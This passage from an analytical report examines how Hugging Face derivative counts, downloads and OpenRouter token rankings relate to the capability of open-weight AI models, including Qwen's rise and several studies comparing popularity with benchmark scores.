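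Under these rules, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Chinese models as a group had 70 percent that month, nearly all of it Qwen's. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and fell to 11 percent. Qwen's February share may have been unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe 40 percent as Qwen's minimum since May 2025. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, Stanford researchers used another count and also found a Chinese majority, with 63 percent of new fine-tuned models in September 2025 built on Chinese base models.

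Qwen's share looks much smaller in a count that covers every kind of model and all past years. Its 113,000 derivatives are roughly 15 percent of the 741,419 links that Wang and colleagues found in February 2026. Both percentages can be correct, because Qwen has become the usual starting point for new work on language models, while the Hub also holds years of derivatives of image, speech and text-classification models.

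A minimum of five downloads does not exclude all junk models, as the wave of spam in June 2024 showed. The spam also affects Lambert and Brand's account of when Qwen took the lead. They write that Qwen became the primary choice of base model as early as June 2024, the month of the spam wave, but also that Meta's lead in derivatives was largest in the second half of that year. Qwen's lasting lead therefore probably began later, after Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024.

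Automated uploads are becoming harder to separate from human ones. According to 凤凰网, programs that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven of the Hub's new repositories in September 2026. Hugging Face takes Qwen's steady daily gains as a sign that adoption does not depend only on new releases, which is plausible, but scheduled software could produce the same pattern.

### Adapters, fine-tunes and quantized versions

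The table that ranks developers also breaks down their derivatives by type, which gives a better idea of what people wanted from each base model. Its total for Qwen, 134,553, is between Hugging Face's March and August figures, so the data probably date from about May 2026.

| Developer | Derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 97.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
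| Stability AI | 12,939 | 83.2% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen | 134,553 | 70.1% | 21.5% | 7.1% |
| Google | 74,703 | 52.0% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Meta ("meta" account) | 38,818 | 34.1% | 54.2% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek | 7,439 | 28.2% | 42.1% | 23.5% |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 21.6% | 74.1% | 4.0% |
| LeRobot | 5,162 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The remaining derivatives are in a category called "other". This probably includes merges, since the table shows none for any developer.

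Adapters are popular because they take few resources to make. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains two small matrices beside each large one. A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 adds one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and another of 16 by 4,096, which together contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent of the original matrix's total. One person with a good home computer can therefore make an adapter for a single visual style or character.

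Black Forest Labs' 37,779 adapters build on only seventeen base models, one of which, FLUX.1-dev, had more direct derivatives than any other model in Laufer and colleagues' data. These adapters all reflect demand for one general ability, image generation, which people narrow to their own needs. Qwen's adapters are harder to interpret because language models can do many jobs and the table does not record which one each adapter serves.

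Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. For a large model, this needs far more memory than training an adapter, but for a small one the difference hardly matters. Developers whose models have many full fine-tunes therefore often make small, specialised models. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics project, has 5,155 fine-tunes of only eleven base models, which is consistent with people training a separate version for each robot and task. OpenAI's downloadable models include Whisper, a speech transcription model that people fine-tune for particular languages. Nearly all the derivatives of the Arabic models from Beirut are full fine-tunes too. A high share of full fine-tunes can indicate demand for models that do one job well, although it also reflects the size and age of the base models.

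Quantized versions show that people want to run a model on cheaper hardware or their own machines, not that they want it to do something new. DeepSeek has the largest share of quantized versions among the twenty developers in the ranking, probably because its main models are too large for most users to run without compression.

The number of quantized versions is uncertain, however. The AI Wire reports that the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models by August, only 54 of them from Qwen itself. The table lists 9,564 quantized versions of Qwen. Growth cannot explain the difference, because Qwen gained only about 17,000 derivatives of all types between the two counts. The table may file many conversions under another type or omit conversions of fine-tunes. If all 28,531 are among the 151,448 derivatives that Hugging Face counted, quantized versions make up at least 19 percent of Qwen's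 total rather than 7 percent.

Who made a derivative also matters. The AI Wire reports that most American models with more than 100 billion parameters released in 2026 build on Chinese models. Interconnects gives the example of Composer, which the company behind the coding tool Cursor fine-tuned from a large Chinese model. Fine-tuning a model of that size is expensive, so a company has good reason to compare the alternatives first. Its choice is better evidence of a base model's capability than a hobbyist's adapter, yet it adds at most one to the count of derivatives.

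### How derivatives build up over time

Scientific papers and base models gain followers in a similar way, with an early burst of interest that later fades. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, used this likeness to adapt a formula that Wang, Song and Barabási had developed in 2013 to describe how papers gather citations. It gives the total number of fine-tunes, c, that a base model has t months after its release:

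c(t) = m · (exp[λ · Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)] − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other symbols have these meanings:

- μ, or immediacy, sets how soon the growth comes. A lower value means earlier growth.
- σ, or longevity, sets how widely the growth is spread over time.
- λ, or relative fitness, sets the final total. As t increases, Φ approaches 1 and c approaches m · (exp[λ] − 1).
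- m is a fixed scale. The citation formula uses 30, roughly the number of references in a paper. Fine-tunes have no such natural number, so Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1.

Differentiating the formula gives the rate of new fine-tunes as λ · (c + m) · dΦ/dt. The underlying assumption is that a model gains fine-tunes faster the more it already has, until its age slows the growth. This is the self-reinforcing popularity that Rai describes, in mathematical form.

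For example, for a base model with λ = 5, μ = ln 6 and σ = 1, the formula predicts about 11 fine-tunes after six months, 43 after a year and 97 after two years, with a final total of 147. If λ were 6, the final total would be 402, so small errors in estimating λ lead to large errors in the forecast.

Bhandari and colleagues fitted the formula to monthly counts of fine-tunes from the Hub and report that it works reasonably well for most models. This result is weaker than it seems, because many of the fitted λ values are about 1 or lower. A λ of 1 implies a final total of fewer than two fine-tunes, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can match almost any record that short. For some other models the fitted λ is 100,000 or more, which implies an impossibly large final total. The paper attributes such values to sudden jumps, which the curve cannot follow but which a forecaster would most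 like to predict.

From 20 days of downloads, Bhandari and colleagues forecast that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion cumulative downloads within 75 days. In Lambert and Brand's data, all Chinese models other than Qwen, including DeepSeek's, had about 208 million downloads combined by March 2026, more than a year after R1's release. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least six.

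In the fitted data, developers concentrated on a few base models, with 52 of the 4,121 (1.26 percent) accounting for 80 percent of all fine-tunes. The true number of fine-tunes was probably higher, since the team identified them by tags and model names and expected to miss some because of inconsistent labels. Interconnects likewise found that the share of fine-tunes going to Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek grew in 2025, even though many more organisations had begun to release open models.

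Engagement with a model usually peaks almost immediately after release and then declines. It lasts six weeks on average, according to *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi and colleagues, which Hugging Face cites in its spring review. The research appears to rely largely on community activity such as discussions, so the figure does not mean that people stop running a model after six weeks.

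Whole families last much longer. The ten largest family trees in the study by Laufer and colleagues grew along S-curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. New versions can renew interest in a family, and Hugging Face observes that developers who stop releasing them tend to lose share quickly. Llama has been a partial exception, keeping about a tenth of new derivatives even though Meta released few new open models in the year to March 2026. A large count soon after release may reflect only curiosity, but developers who still choose a model a year later are more likely to have found it useful or built their tools around it.

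### Robotics and science datasets

People who want a model to do something new usually need data for it, so the datasets they publish can reveal demand before good models exist. Robotics is the clearest case. Hugging Face reports that its Hub had 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. Within three years, robotics went from the 44th-largest dataset category to the largest, ahead of text generation, which was second with about 5,000.

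The autumn report gives a slightly different ranking. UA.News' *Robotics data became the second most popular data type on Hugging Face*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, puts robotics second, behind text generation. 凤凰网 gives the same ranking and adds that the number of robotics datasets grew fifteenfold in a year. Text generation would have had to grow more than fivefold to pass the 2025 robotics total, and even more to stay ahead as robotics kept growing, so a change in how Hugging Face sorts datasets seems likelier than a real reversal. Both reports show robotics rising from near the bottom of the list to first or second place.

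The datasets vary so much in size that their number is a poor measure of the amount of data. RoboMIND, one of the larger ones, contains more than 107,000 recordings of robots performing 479 tasks, but it counts as one dataset, just like a hobbyist's few recordings of a robot arm. Some of the growth probably also comes from better tools. LeRobot provides software for training robots and sharing the results, and its number of stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, nearly tripled in a year.

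The increase is good evidence that more people are trying to train robots, but not that robots have become more capable. It may even be evidence against that, because people collect training data for tasks that existing models do not yet do well enough.

Science shows a similar gap between interest and ability. 凤凰网 reports that users added 18,400 scientific datasets between 1 January and 20 November 2026, compared with 4,200 in the same period of 2025, after Hugging Face had removed bulk uploads by a few accounts. The number of new scientific models rose from about 6,200 to 14,800. Yet on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent and most other open models scored below 10 percent, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent. Specialised scientific models may do much better at their own tasks than these general models, but the number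 of scientific uploads does not indicate how far the general open models trail GPT-6 Astra.

### Public applications

Most people can use a derivative model only after someone builds it into an application. The Hub hosts small applications called Spaces, which run in a web browser and range from demonstrations of a single model to working tools. Wang and colleagues used Spaces to study which models get built into applications. Across 1.06 million Spaces, they recorded a link whenever a Space listed a model in its metadata, which gave 667,817 links. To separate outside interest from self-promotion, they also identified the links in which the Space and the model belonged to different accounts.

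Only a small share of models appeared in any Space, and a limited set had most of the links. Models with many downloads and likes were more likely to appear, as were models whose pages stated their task, software library and licence. But the models that appeared in applications were not simply those with the most derivatives. A model can be a popular starting point for fine-tuning and rarely appear in an application, or the reverse. Derivative counts therefore show what developers want to modify, which may differ from what they want to offer to users.

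Spaces are limited evidence because many are demonstrations that few people visit, and companies run their commercial products elsewhere. An application that calls a model without listing it in the metadata adds no link.

Among new Spaces that Hugging Face could classify, the share related to AI agents, including the tools and connections that agents need, rose from 3 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in January to September 2026, according to 凤凰网. Programs that identify themselves as agents created about 3,000 Spaces in April and 6,500 in September. The figures show great interest in building agents, but they no longer count only Spaces that people made by hand.

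### Image models made to depict real people

Derivative totals include models made for harmful uses as well as harmless ones. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for image models modified to produce pictures of identifiable people, usually without any sign of consent. They searched the Hub and Civitai, a platform that specialises in image models.

They collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They also examined 15,349 derivatives of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, across both platforms. For this part they left out quantized versions, plain copies and models with very few downloads, and judged from each model's name and description whether its maker intended it to depict a real person. They used only this public information and did not generate any images.

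They found almost 35,000 such models, which had been downloaded about 15 million times since November 2022. Most were adapters. Of the about 2,000 models they analyzed in detail, 96 percent depicted women, and many had descriptions or tags that suggested sexual use, which the platforms' rules prohibit. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to social media users with fewer than 10,000 followers. New models of this kind appeared faster after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, so a better base model seems to have increased the supply.

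Hawkins and colleagues consider their figures an undercount, because people also share such models in private groups. Counts from the Hub would have missed most of the public ones too, since Civitai hosted the overwhelming majority. Civitai also hosts far more image derivatives in general. An earlier study that Hawkins and colleagues cite found more than 100,000 modified versions of Stable Diffusion there, whereas the Hub table lists 12,939 derivatives for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Anyone who relies on the Hub alone will underestimate how much people want to customise image models and will learn little about what many of them want to depict.

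## Tests of whether popular models are better models

Researchers can check whether popular models are better by giving many models the same questions and comparing their scores with their download counts. Two studies that did this for individual models found that downloads are a poor guide to which ones are best. Downloads match benchmark scores better in comparisons between countries, as Chinese open-weight models passed American ones first in benchmark scores and then in downloads.

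### Better models that few people download

A few models receive nearly all the downloads on the Hub. Users may have found the best models, or they may be unable to tell which models are good and fall back on well-known ones. To find out which, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, looked for little-used models that outperform the popular ones. By their definition, a model is a "hidden gem" for a task if it meets three conditions within its family tree:

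- It is not in the top 1 percent by downloads.
- It is in the top 1 percent by score on the task.
- It scores higher than every model in the top 1 percent by downloads.

They compared models only within a tree because fine-tunes of the same base model cost the same to run, which rules out price as the reason users prefer one of them. They chose up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters from each of four trees, taking the 300 most popular of each kind and 100 others at random. Many failed to download or run, which left 2,026 models, so the top 1 percent of a tree was only about three to seven models.

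The models answered 500 questions from each of five tests, which covered school science, working out what a pronoun refers to, general knowledge, short Python programs and primary-school maths. The table shows the popular model's score followed by the hidden gem's, in percent. The hidden gem can differ between columns.

| Tree | Maths | Coding | General knowledge | All five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
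| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.5 → 89.0 | 68.6 → 73.3 | 65.5 → 67.8 | 71.6 → 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 → 92.1 | 80.9 → 82.1 | 71.3 → 73.9 | 78.3 → 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.6 → 80.7 | 47.0 → 58.8 | 56.6 → 66.2 | 55.6 → 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 83.2 → 96.0 | 65.6 → 68.8 | 64.1 → 71.6 | 71.3 → 74.7 |

The two official releases in the Qwen2.5-3B tree had more than 80 percent of that tree's downloads. In the Llama tree, the best model overall had orders of magnitude fewer downloads than Meta's official chat version. Kahana and colleagues also state that 0.0015 percent of the Hub's models account for 95 percent of its downloads, but this is probably a slip. That would be about 30 models, too few to fit Friedman's figures. A fraction of 0.0015, or 0.15 percent, would fit much better.

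Some of the smaller gains may be luck. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of one to two percentage points, and picking the best of several hundred models on those same questions favours models that happened to do well. Several of the Qwen gains are no larger than the standard error. The maths gains for Llama and Mistral are far too large to be luck, although Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and was weak at maths, which left fine-tuners a lot of room to improve it.

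The Llama model that scored 96.0 percent in maths was much easier to find than most of the other hidden gems. It is an official Nvidia fine-tune, and its page reports a result on the same maths test, though someone who wanted a general chatbot had good reason to download Meta's version instead. Of the 24 gems the study identified, 19 had no performance figures on their pages, and three others reported only results for South-East Asian languages.

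These results show that users often miss the best model, but downloads still helped them avoid bad ones. Many models in each tree were poor or broken. The best official release ranked 30th of 650 in the Qwen2.5-7B tree and 41st of 617 in the Llama tree. Its worst result was 62nd of 280, in the Mistral tree. Across the four trees, the best official release scored 11 to 18 percentage points higher than a model picked at random.

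A short test identified strong models better than download counts did. Kahana and colleagues designed a search that tests every model on the same few questions, keeps the best 100, and then repeatedly drops the weaker ones and tests the rest on more questions. When it used an average of ten questions per model, the search chose models with average ranks between about 3rd and 16th, well above the official release in every tree. With 50 questions per model, it usually found one of the best few.

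### Popularity among sentiment models

*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) studied models that label a text as positive, negative or neutral. The study found 1,207 of these on the Hub and tested the 500 most downloaded on tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. It also sorted the texts into easy, ambiguous and hard, according to how reliably a separate model learned to label each one.

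They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by downloads with their ranking by performance. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The team tested each model twice, first as downloaded and then after fine-tuning it on texts from the same source as the test. An asterisk marks results too close to zero to be statistically significant.

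| Texts | As downloaded | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, easy | 0.270 | −0.089* |
| Tweets, ambiguous | 0.241 | −0.145 |
| Tweets, hard | 0.085* | 0.147 |
| Reviews, easy | 0.255 | −0.125 |
| Reviews, ambiguous | 0.243 | −0.142 |
| Reviews, hard | 0.241 | 0.206 |
| Financial news, easy | 0.196 | −0.069* |

Before fine-tuning, more popular models did slightly better. The highest correlation was 0.27, so a model's download rank accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in its score rank. The team also collected 1,000 new Reddit comments, which four students labelled by hand, and found almost the same correlation, 0.266.

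After fine-tuning, the score reflects how good a starting point the model is. Most models that had done badly improved on the easy and ambiguous texts, which turned the popular models' small advantage into a slight disadvantage. On hard texts, popularity still correlated with higher scores, but this may not mean that popular models are better. Many hard texts probably have wrong labels, and a model that has learned the task well will disagree with those labels and lose points.

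The true relation may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest. The 100 most downloaded models had over 99.99 percent of the downloads, so the order of the other 400 depended on very small differences in downloads. Some popular models were also tested on text they were not made for. Kadasi and colleagues cite german-sentiment-bert as a popular model that performs poorly, since it ranked 12th by downloads but 266th on easy tweets. However, the tweets are in English, and people presumably download that model to use on German text.

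Kadasi and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other tasks, and they lacked the resources to test large models such as Llama. Sentiment analysis is an old task that many small models do well enough, so users have little reason to look for a better model. Someone choosing a large general model has more to gain from comparing the options, and can look up benchmark scores and reviews. The study is therefore good evidence about the small, specialised models that make up much of the Hub, but weak evidence about open-weight models near the frontier.

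Downloads were much more closely related to documentation than to performance. Four annotators checked each model's page for 39 items, such as its training data and intended use. The share of items with full information had a correlation of 0.619 with downloads, but at most 0.231 with performance. Users could not rely on developers' published scores either. Those scores averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the models averaged 0.41 on the Reddit comments. Part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of the comments, because the students often disagreed about the labels.

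### Predicting downloads from a model's page

If well-documented models tend to be downloaded more, it should be possible to predict a model's popularity without running it. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 66,909 models, using 31 features that included the length of the model's page, the number of code examples and links, the number of files and the size of the model. All the models were at least six months old, took up at least 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes) and had at least two likes. The likes requirement removed 93 percent of the models that met the other two requirements.

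The team classed the top 10 percent of models by monthly downloads as popular and the bottom 80 percent as unpopular, and left out the rest. They then trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to tell the two groups apart. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.861, which means it would score a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

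The AUC of 0.861 is a different measure from accuracy, the share of models the program classifies correctly. Its accuracy is 90.6 percent, but a program that called every model unpopular would reach 88.9 percent, because only about 111 of every 1,000 models in the two groups are popular. The program labels about 80 of every 1,000 as popular, and 49 of those are, so it misses more than half of the popular models. Leaving out the middle group made the task easier, since those models are the hardest to classify.

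Page length was the most useful feature. Popular models' pages had a median of 451 words, and unpopular models' pages had 234. When the team shuffled the page lengths among the models to remove the information they carried, the AUC fell by 0.035. Shuffling model size lowered it by 0.027, and shuffling the number of links to GitHub by 0.024.

None of this shows that a longer page brings more downloads. A large company may build a better model, write a longer page for it and already have many followers, in which case page length and downloads would rise together even if nobody read the page. Developers may also add documentation after a model becomes popular. Wu and colleagues collected the pages and download counts on the same day, so they cannot tell which came first, and they state that their results do not establish causes.

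Their study also cannot show whether popular models are better, because it did not measure performance. The closest feature to a performance measure was whether the developer had listed test results in the model's metadata, and popular and unpopular models hardly differed in this. A long page may be a sign of a careful developer and a good model, so the high AUC does not rule out that performance affects downloads.

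The patterns also varied between groups of developers. When the team trained the program on one group, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, the AUC for downloads was 0.171 lower on average than when the team used the same group for both. A feature that helps predict which company models are popular may therefore be of little use in predicting which university models are.

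### Kimi K2 Thinking and other capable models with few downloads

Large models near the open-weight frontier receive much more attention than sentiment models, but their downloads can still be much higher or lower than their scores would suggest. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it that month and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release. It trailed the leading American closed models but improved on earlier open-weight models. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

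| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 50.5 | 42.2 | 26.7 |
| Security puzzles (Cybench) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 16.7 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 56.2 | 42.6 | 25.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 83.8 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 84.3 | 72.9 | 58.3 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than R1 on all eight of CAISI's tests and higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven. Yet a month after its release, it had only 10 percent as many downloads from the Hub as R1 had at the same point, and less than 5 percent as many as gpt-oss.

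Size explains part of the gap with gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, while gpt-oss has versions with 120 billion and 20 billion, and the smaller one runs on a good home computer. In Lambert and Brand's data, Kimi K2 Thinking had 385,000 downloads after 30 days, 14 percent of the 2.7 million for the larger gpt-oss alone. CAISI's lower percentage probably counts both versions. On the Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model with others of its size, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 1.77 after 30 days and about 1 after 60, so its downloads were ordinary for its size.

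Size explains much less of the gap with R1, which has 671 billion parameters and also needs a server. R1 became world-famous in January 2025, while CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Users may respond more to a model's lead over the alternatives at release, and to how much they hear about it, than to its score.

DeepSeek's R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528, allow a closer comparison because they are the same size. The update beat the original on seven of CAISI's eight tests, including by 19 percentage points in fixing software bugs. By 23 May 2026, however, the original had 24.8 million downloads and the update 8.8 million. The original's four-month head start is too short to explain this gap. Many users probably already had the original's name in their software, or knew only that name.

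Models of similar size from different developers can also have very different download counts. At the start of 2026, Interconnects placed gpt-oss 120B slightly behind MiniMax's M2 on an index of benchmark scores. Ninety days after release, M2's successor, M2.1, had 372,000 downloads, while gpt-oss 120B had 10.3 million, about 28 times as many. M2.1 and gpt-oss 120B are in the same size class on the Relative Adoption Metric.

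Moonshot AI's later models attracted more users. Kimi K2.5 had 10.4 million downloads after 90 days, compared with 1.1 million for K2 Thinking. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks mobile apps, estimated that Kimi had more than 930,000 downloads in one week, three times as many as the week before (Fortune, 2026). These were probably downloads of the Kimi app, not the model's files. Anyone who judged Moonshot AI by how popular K2 Thinking was in its first month would have underestimated both the company's ability at the time and its later popularity.

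### Benchmark leads and download leads between countries

Lambert argues in Interconnects that developers adopt Chinese open models mainly because these are the most capable ones available, and only secondarily for their licences, sizes and documentation. The timing is consistent with this, since Chinese open models led on Arena from December 2024 but in cumulative downloads only from late July 2025.

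A country that starts behind in cumulative downloads can lead in monthly downloads for a long time before it leads in the total. Its deficit grows until its monthly downloads match its rival's, and shrinks only once they exceed them. This delay makes users seem slower than they were.

In Lambert and Brand's totals, Chinese models had 97 million downloads at the start of March 2025 and American models had 177 million. By the end of July, Chinese models were 23 million ahead. They must therefore have had 103 million more downloads than American models over those five months, or about 20 million more per month on average. This means Chinese models probably took the lead in monthly downloads by the spring, three to five months after they took the lead on Arena. A large part of the delay in total downloads thus arises because the totals include the lead American models had already built up.

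The July date is approximate because Lambert and Brand were switching data sources that month. They had been using Hugging Face's historical data, from which they removed unusual spikes, and were moving to their own daily records, which they did not filter.

However, the two leads came from different companies. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, put China ahead on Arena, but most downloads of Chinese models are of Qwen models, mainly small ones. DeepSeek V3's strength does not directly explain why someone would choose a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Qwen's small models may also have been the best of their size, but comparing each country's single best model cannot show this.

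There are also only two changes of leadership to learn from. Lambert and Brand describe three periods since late 2023, in which European, then American, then Chinese models had more than half of downloads and new derivatives. The models differed in more than capability. Lambert and Brand attribute the success of Meta's Llama 3 to its permissive licence and range of sizes.

China's lead in downloads has lasted, and its lead in capability probably has too. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites Hugging Face's finding that the largest and most capable open model came from a Chinese lab in almost every month of 2026. Another summary of Hugging Face's figures, by baeke.info (2026), mentions only size. Parameter count is weaker evidence of capability than a test score, so the finding supports a Chinese lead in capability less strongly than Fortune's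 wording suggests.

### Whether derivative counts change before downloads

Derivative counts could give an earlier sign than downloads, because developers often fine-tune a new base model soon after its release. The record of Meta's models is consistent with this but does not establish it. Lambert and Brand date Meta's all-time lead in derivatives to the second half of 2024 and in downloads to the first quarter of 2025. However, the derivative figures are monthly shares and the download figures are running totals, so the derivative figures would change first even if developers and downloaders switched at the same moment.

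Comparing total derivatives with total downloads is fairer. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Qwen had the most derivatives of any model family by the middle of 2025. It passed Llama in total downloads in September, with 325.4 million to 323.7 million. Qwen therefore took the lead in derivatives first, but perhaps by only two or three months, and this is a single case in which one of the dates is imprecise.

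It is less clear whether derivatives changed before benchmark scores. Qwen's share as a base model began its lasting rise about three months before DeepSeek V3 took the lead on Arena in December 2024. But Qwen didn't pass Meta in new derivatives until some point between August 2024 and May 2025, which could have been before or after DeepSeek V3 took the lead.

The early rise may mean that fine-tuners recognised good small models before the overall rankings reflected China's progress. A national ranking based on each country's best model of any size is the wrong comparison for people who fine-tune models with 7 billion parameters. Testing this explanation would require monthly derivative counts and benchmark scores for the same models, grouped by size.

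### When popularity is informative

Popularity is a better indicator of capability for model families over a year or longer than for single models. A family's total covers many models and releases, so one famous launch or one company's automated tests affect it less. If developers keep choosing a family for new work after its rivals have released several new models, its models are probably at least competitive for that work.

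Differences in model size still bias such totals, though comparing families within one size class removes much of the bias. Even then, one family can have far more downloads than another but be only slightly more capable, or no more capable, as with gpt-oss and MiniMax.

A difference in downloads between two models is weak evidence about which is better, especially if both come from established developers. Downloads are more useful for separating a well-known official release from an unknown fine-tune, because many fine-tunes are poor. Someone with a particular task in mind can learn more by testing each model on a few dozen questions from that task.

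## Records of actual use: tokens, conversations and customers

Unlike download counts, records of use can show whether anyone ran a model, and they can include closed models. A company that runs models for paying customers has to measure the text in each request, so it knows which model ran, when, and how many tokens it processed. Some companies also sort the requests by task. But each company sees only its own customers, who differ so much that programming makes up more than half of the use in one record and about 4 percent in another.

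### How OpenRouter counts tokens

Most public figures on token use come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to more than 300 models through one programming interface. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A developer sends a request and names the model to answer it. If several companies host that model, as is common for open-weight models, OpenRouter can choose among them by price and speed. The developer can also name a second model in case the first fails. OpenRouter charges customers 5.5 percent on the credits they buy, and gives them a 1 percent discount if they let it use their requests in its public rankings.

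OpenRouter is most useful to people who often switch between models. A company that has settled on one closed model can buy access directly from the developer and avoid OpenRouter's fee. OpenRouter's customers are therefore probably more willing to try new models, and more sensitive to price, than AI users in general.

According to OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026), a model's token total includes both the text customers send and the text the model generates. Free and paid variants of a model have separate entries, and the totals leave out requests that customers keep private. OpenRouter warns that the rankings measure adoption, not quality, and that a token total is not a count of users, requests or money spent. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same job, so one that reasons at length before answering can rise in the ranking without gaining customers.

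### What 100 trillion tokens were used for

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, mostly from the year to November 2025. The team came from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They saw only each request's time, model, length and cost, not the prompts or answers.

The team identified tasks from labels on about 0.25 percent of prompts, which came from customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. A Google text classifier assigned topics to each prompt based on up to its first 1,000 characters, and the team grouped these topics into categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. A long prompt that opens with general instructions could easily get the wrong label. Consistent labels are available only from May 2025.

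Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent by November. Its share of requests was much smaller, because programmers often send large parts of their code with a question. Programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. If they were four times as long as all the others, a fifth of requests would account for half of the tokens.

Each developer's models attracted a different mix of work:

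| Developer | Main uses of its models on OpenRouter in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| Qwen | Programming, 40–60% |
| OpenAI | Programming and technology, about 29% each by late 2025 |
| Google | A broad mix, with programming down to about 18% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay and casual chat, often over two thirds |

Roleplay accounted for about 52 percent of tokens among open-weight models as a group, and programming for 15 to 20 percent. Roleplay here includes interactive games, stories and conversations with invented characters, some of them sexual. Aubakirova and colleagues think it is popular partly because open-weight models have fewer content restrictions. If they are right, the 52 percent partly reflects refusals by closed models and is not evidence that open-weight models write better fiction.

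The category labels can also be misleading. Across the platform, 80.4 percent of tokens in the science category concerned machine learning and AI, and physics, biology and every other science made up the rest. Science tasks accounted for more than half of the tokens for OpenAI's models early in 2025, but that share may not reflect strong demand for help with research.

Most use was well below the capability frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked OpenRouter's tokens by the benchmark score of the model that processed them, and found even the model at the 90th percentile scored far below the best one available. They found the same on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which has a different set of business customers. Programmers mostly chose models close to the frontier, while people who wanted translation or roleplay chose much weaker ones. A token total that combines these uses therefore gives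 little information about the frontier, but programmers' choices may give some.

### The rankings in late 2026

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reports that OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens in the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, about 41 times as many as in the first week of December 2025. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 alone processed 100 trillion of them, roughly as many as Aubakirova and colleagues had studied in total. Tencent's Hy4 flash was second with 26.6 trillion. The highest-ranked American models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Luna, fifth with 7.4 trillion, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, sixth with 6.6 trillion.

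One model can change the totals quickly. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives 210 trillion tokens for the week before, including 65 trillion processed by the same DeepSeek model. That model therefore accounted for 35 trillion of the platform's 42 trillion increase. A few large customers could cause such a jump, and the public ranking would not show that they had.

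Liu's headline says that Chinese models processed nine times as many tokens as foreign ones, but this ratio covers only the ten most used models. The seven Chinese models in the top ten processed 65.8 percent of all tokens, and the three American ones processed 7.3 percent. The other 27 percent went to models outside the top ten, whose nationality the article does not give. If all of those were American, Chinese models would have processed only about twice as many tokens as foreign ones, so the size of the Chinese lead can't be determined from the top ten alone.

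The same article shows that token share can differ widely from capability. The ten highest scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index all went to non-Chinese models. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked eleventh, 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and was only eighth by tokens on OpenRouter. In code implementation, which accounts for 16.2 percent of spending on OpenRouter, seven of the ten models that customers spent the most on were non-Chinese, the reverse of the split by tokens.

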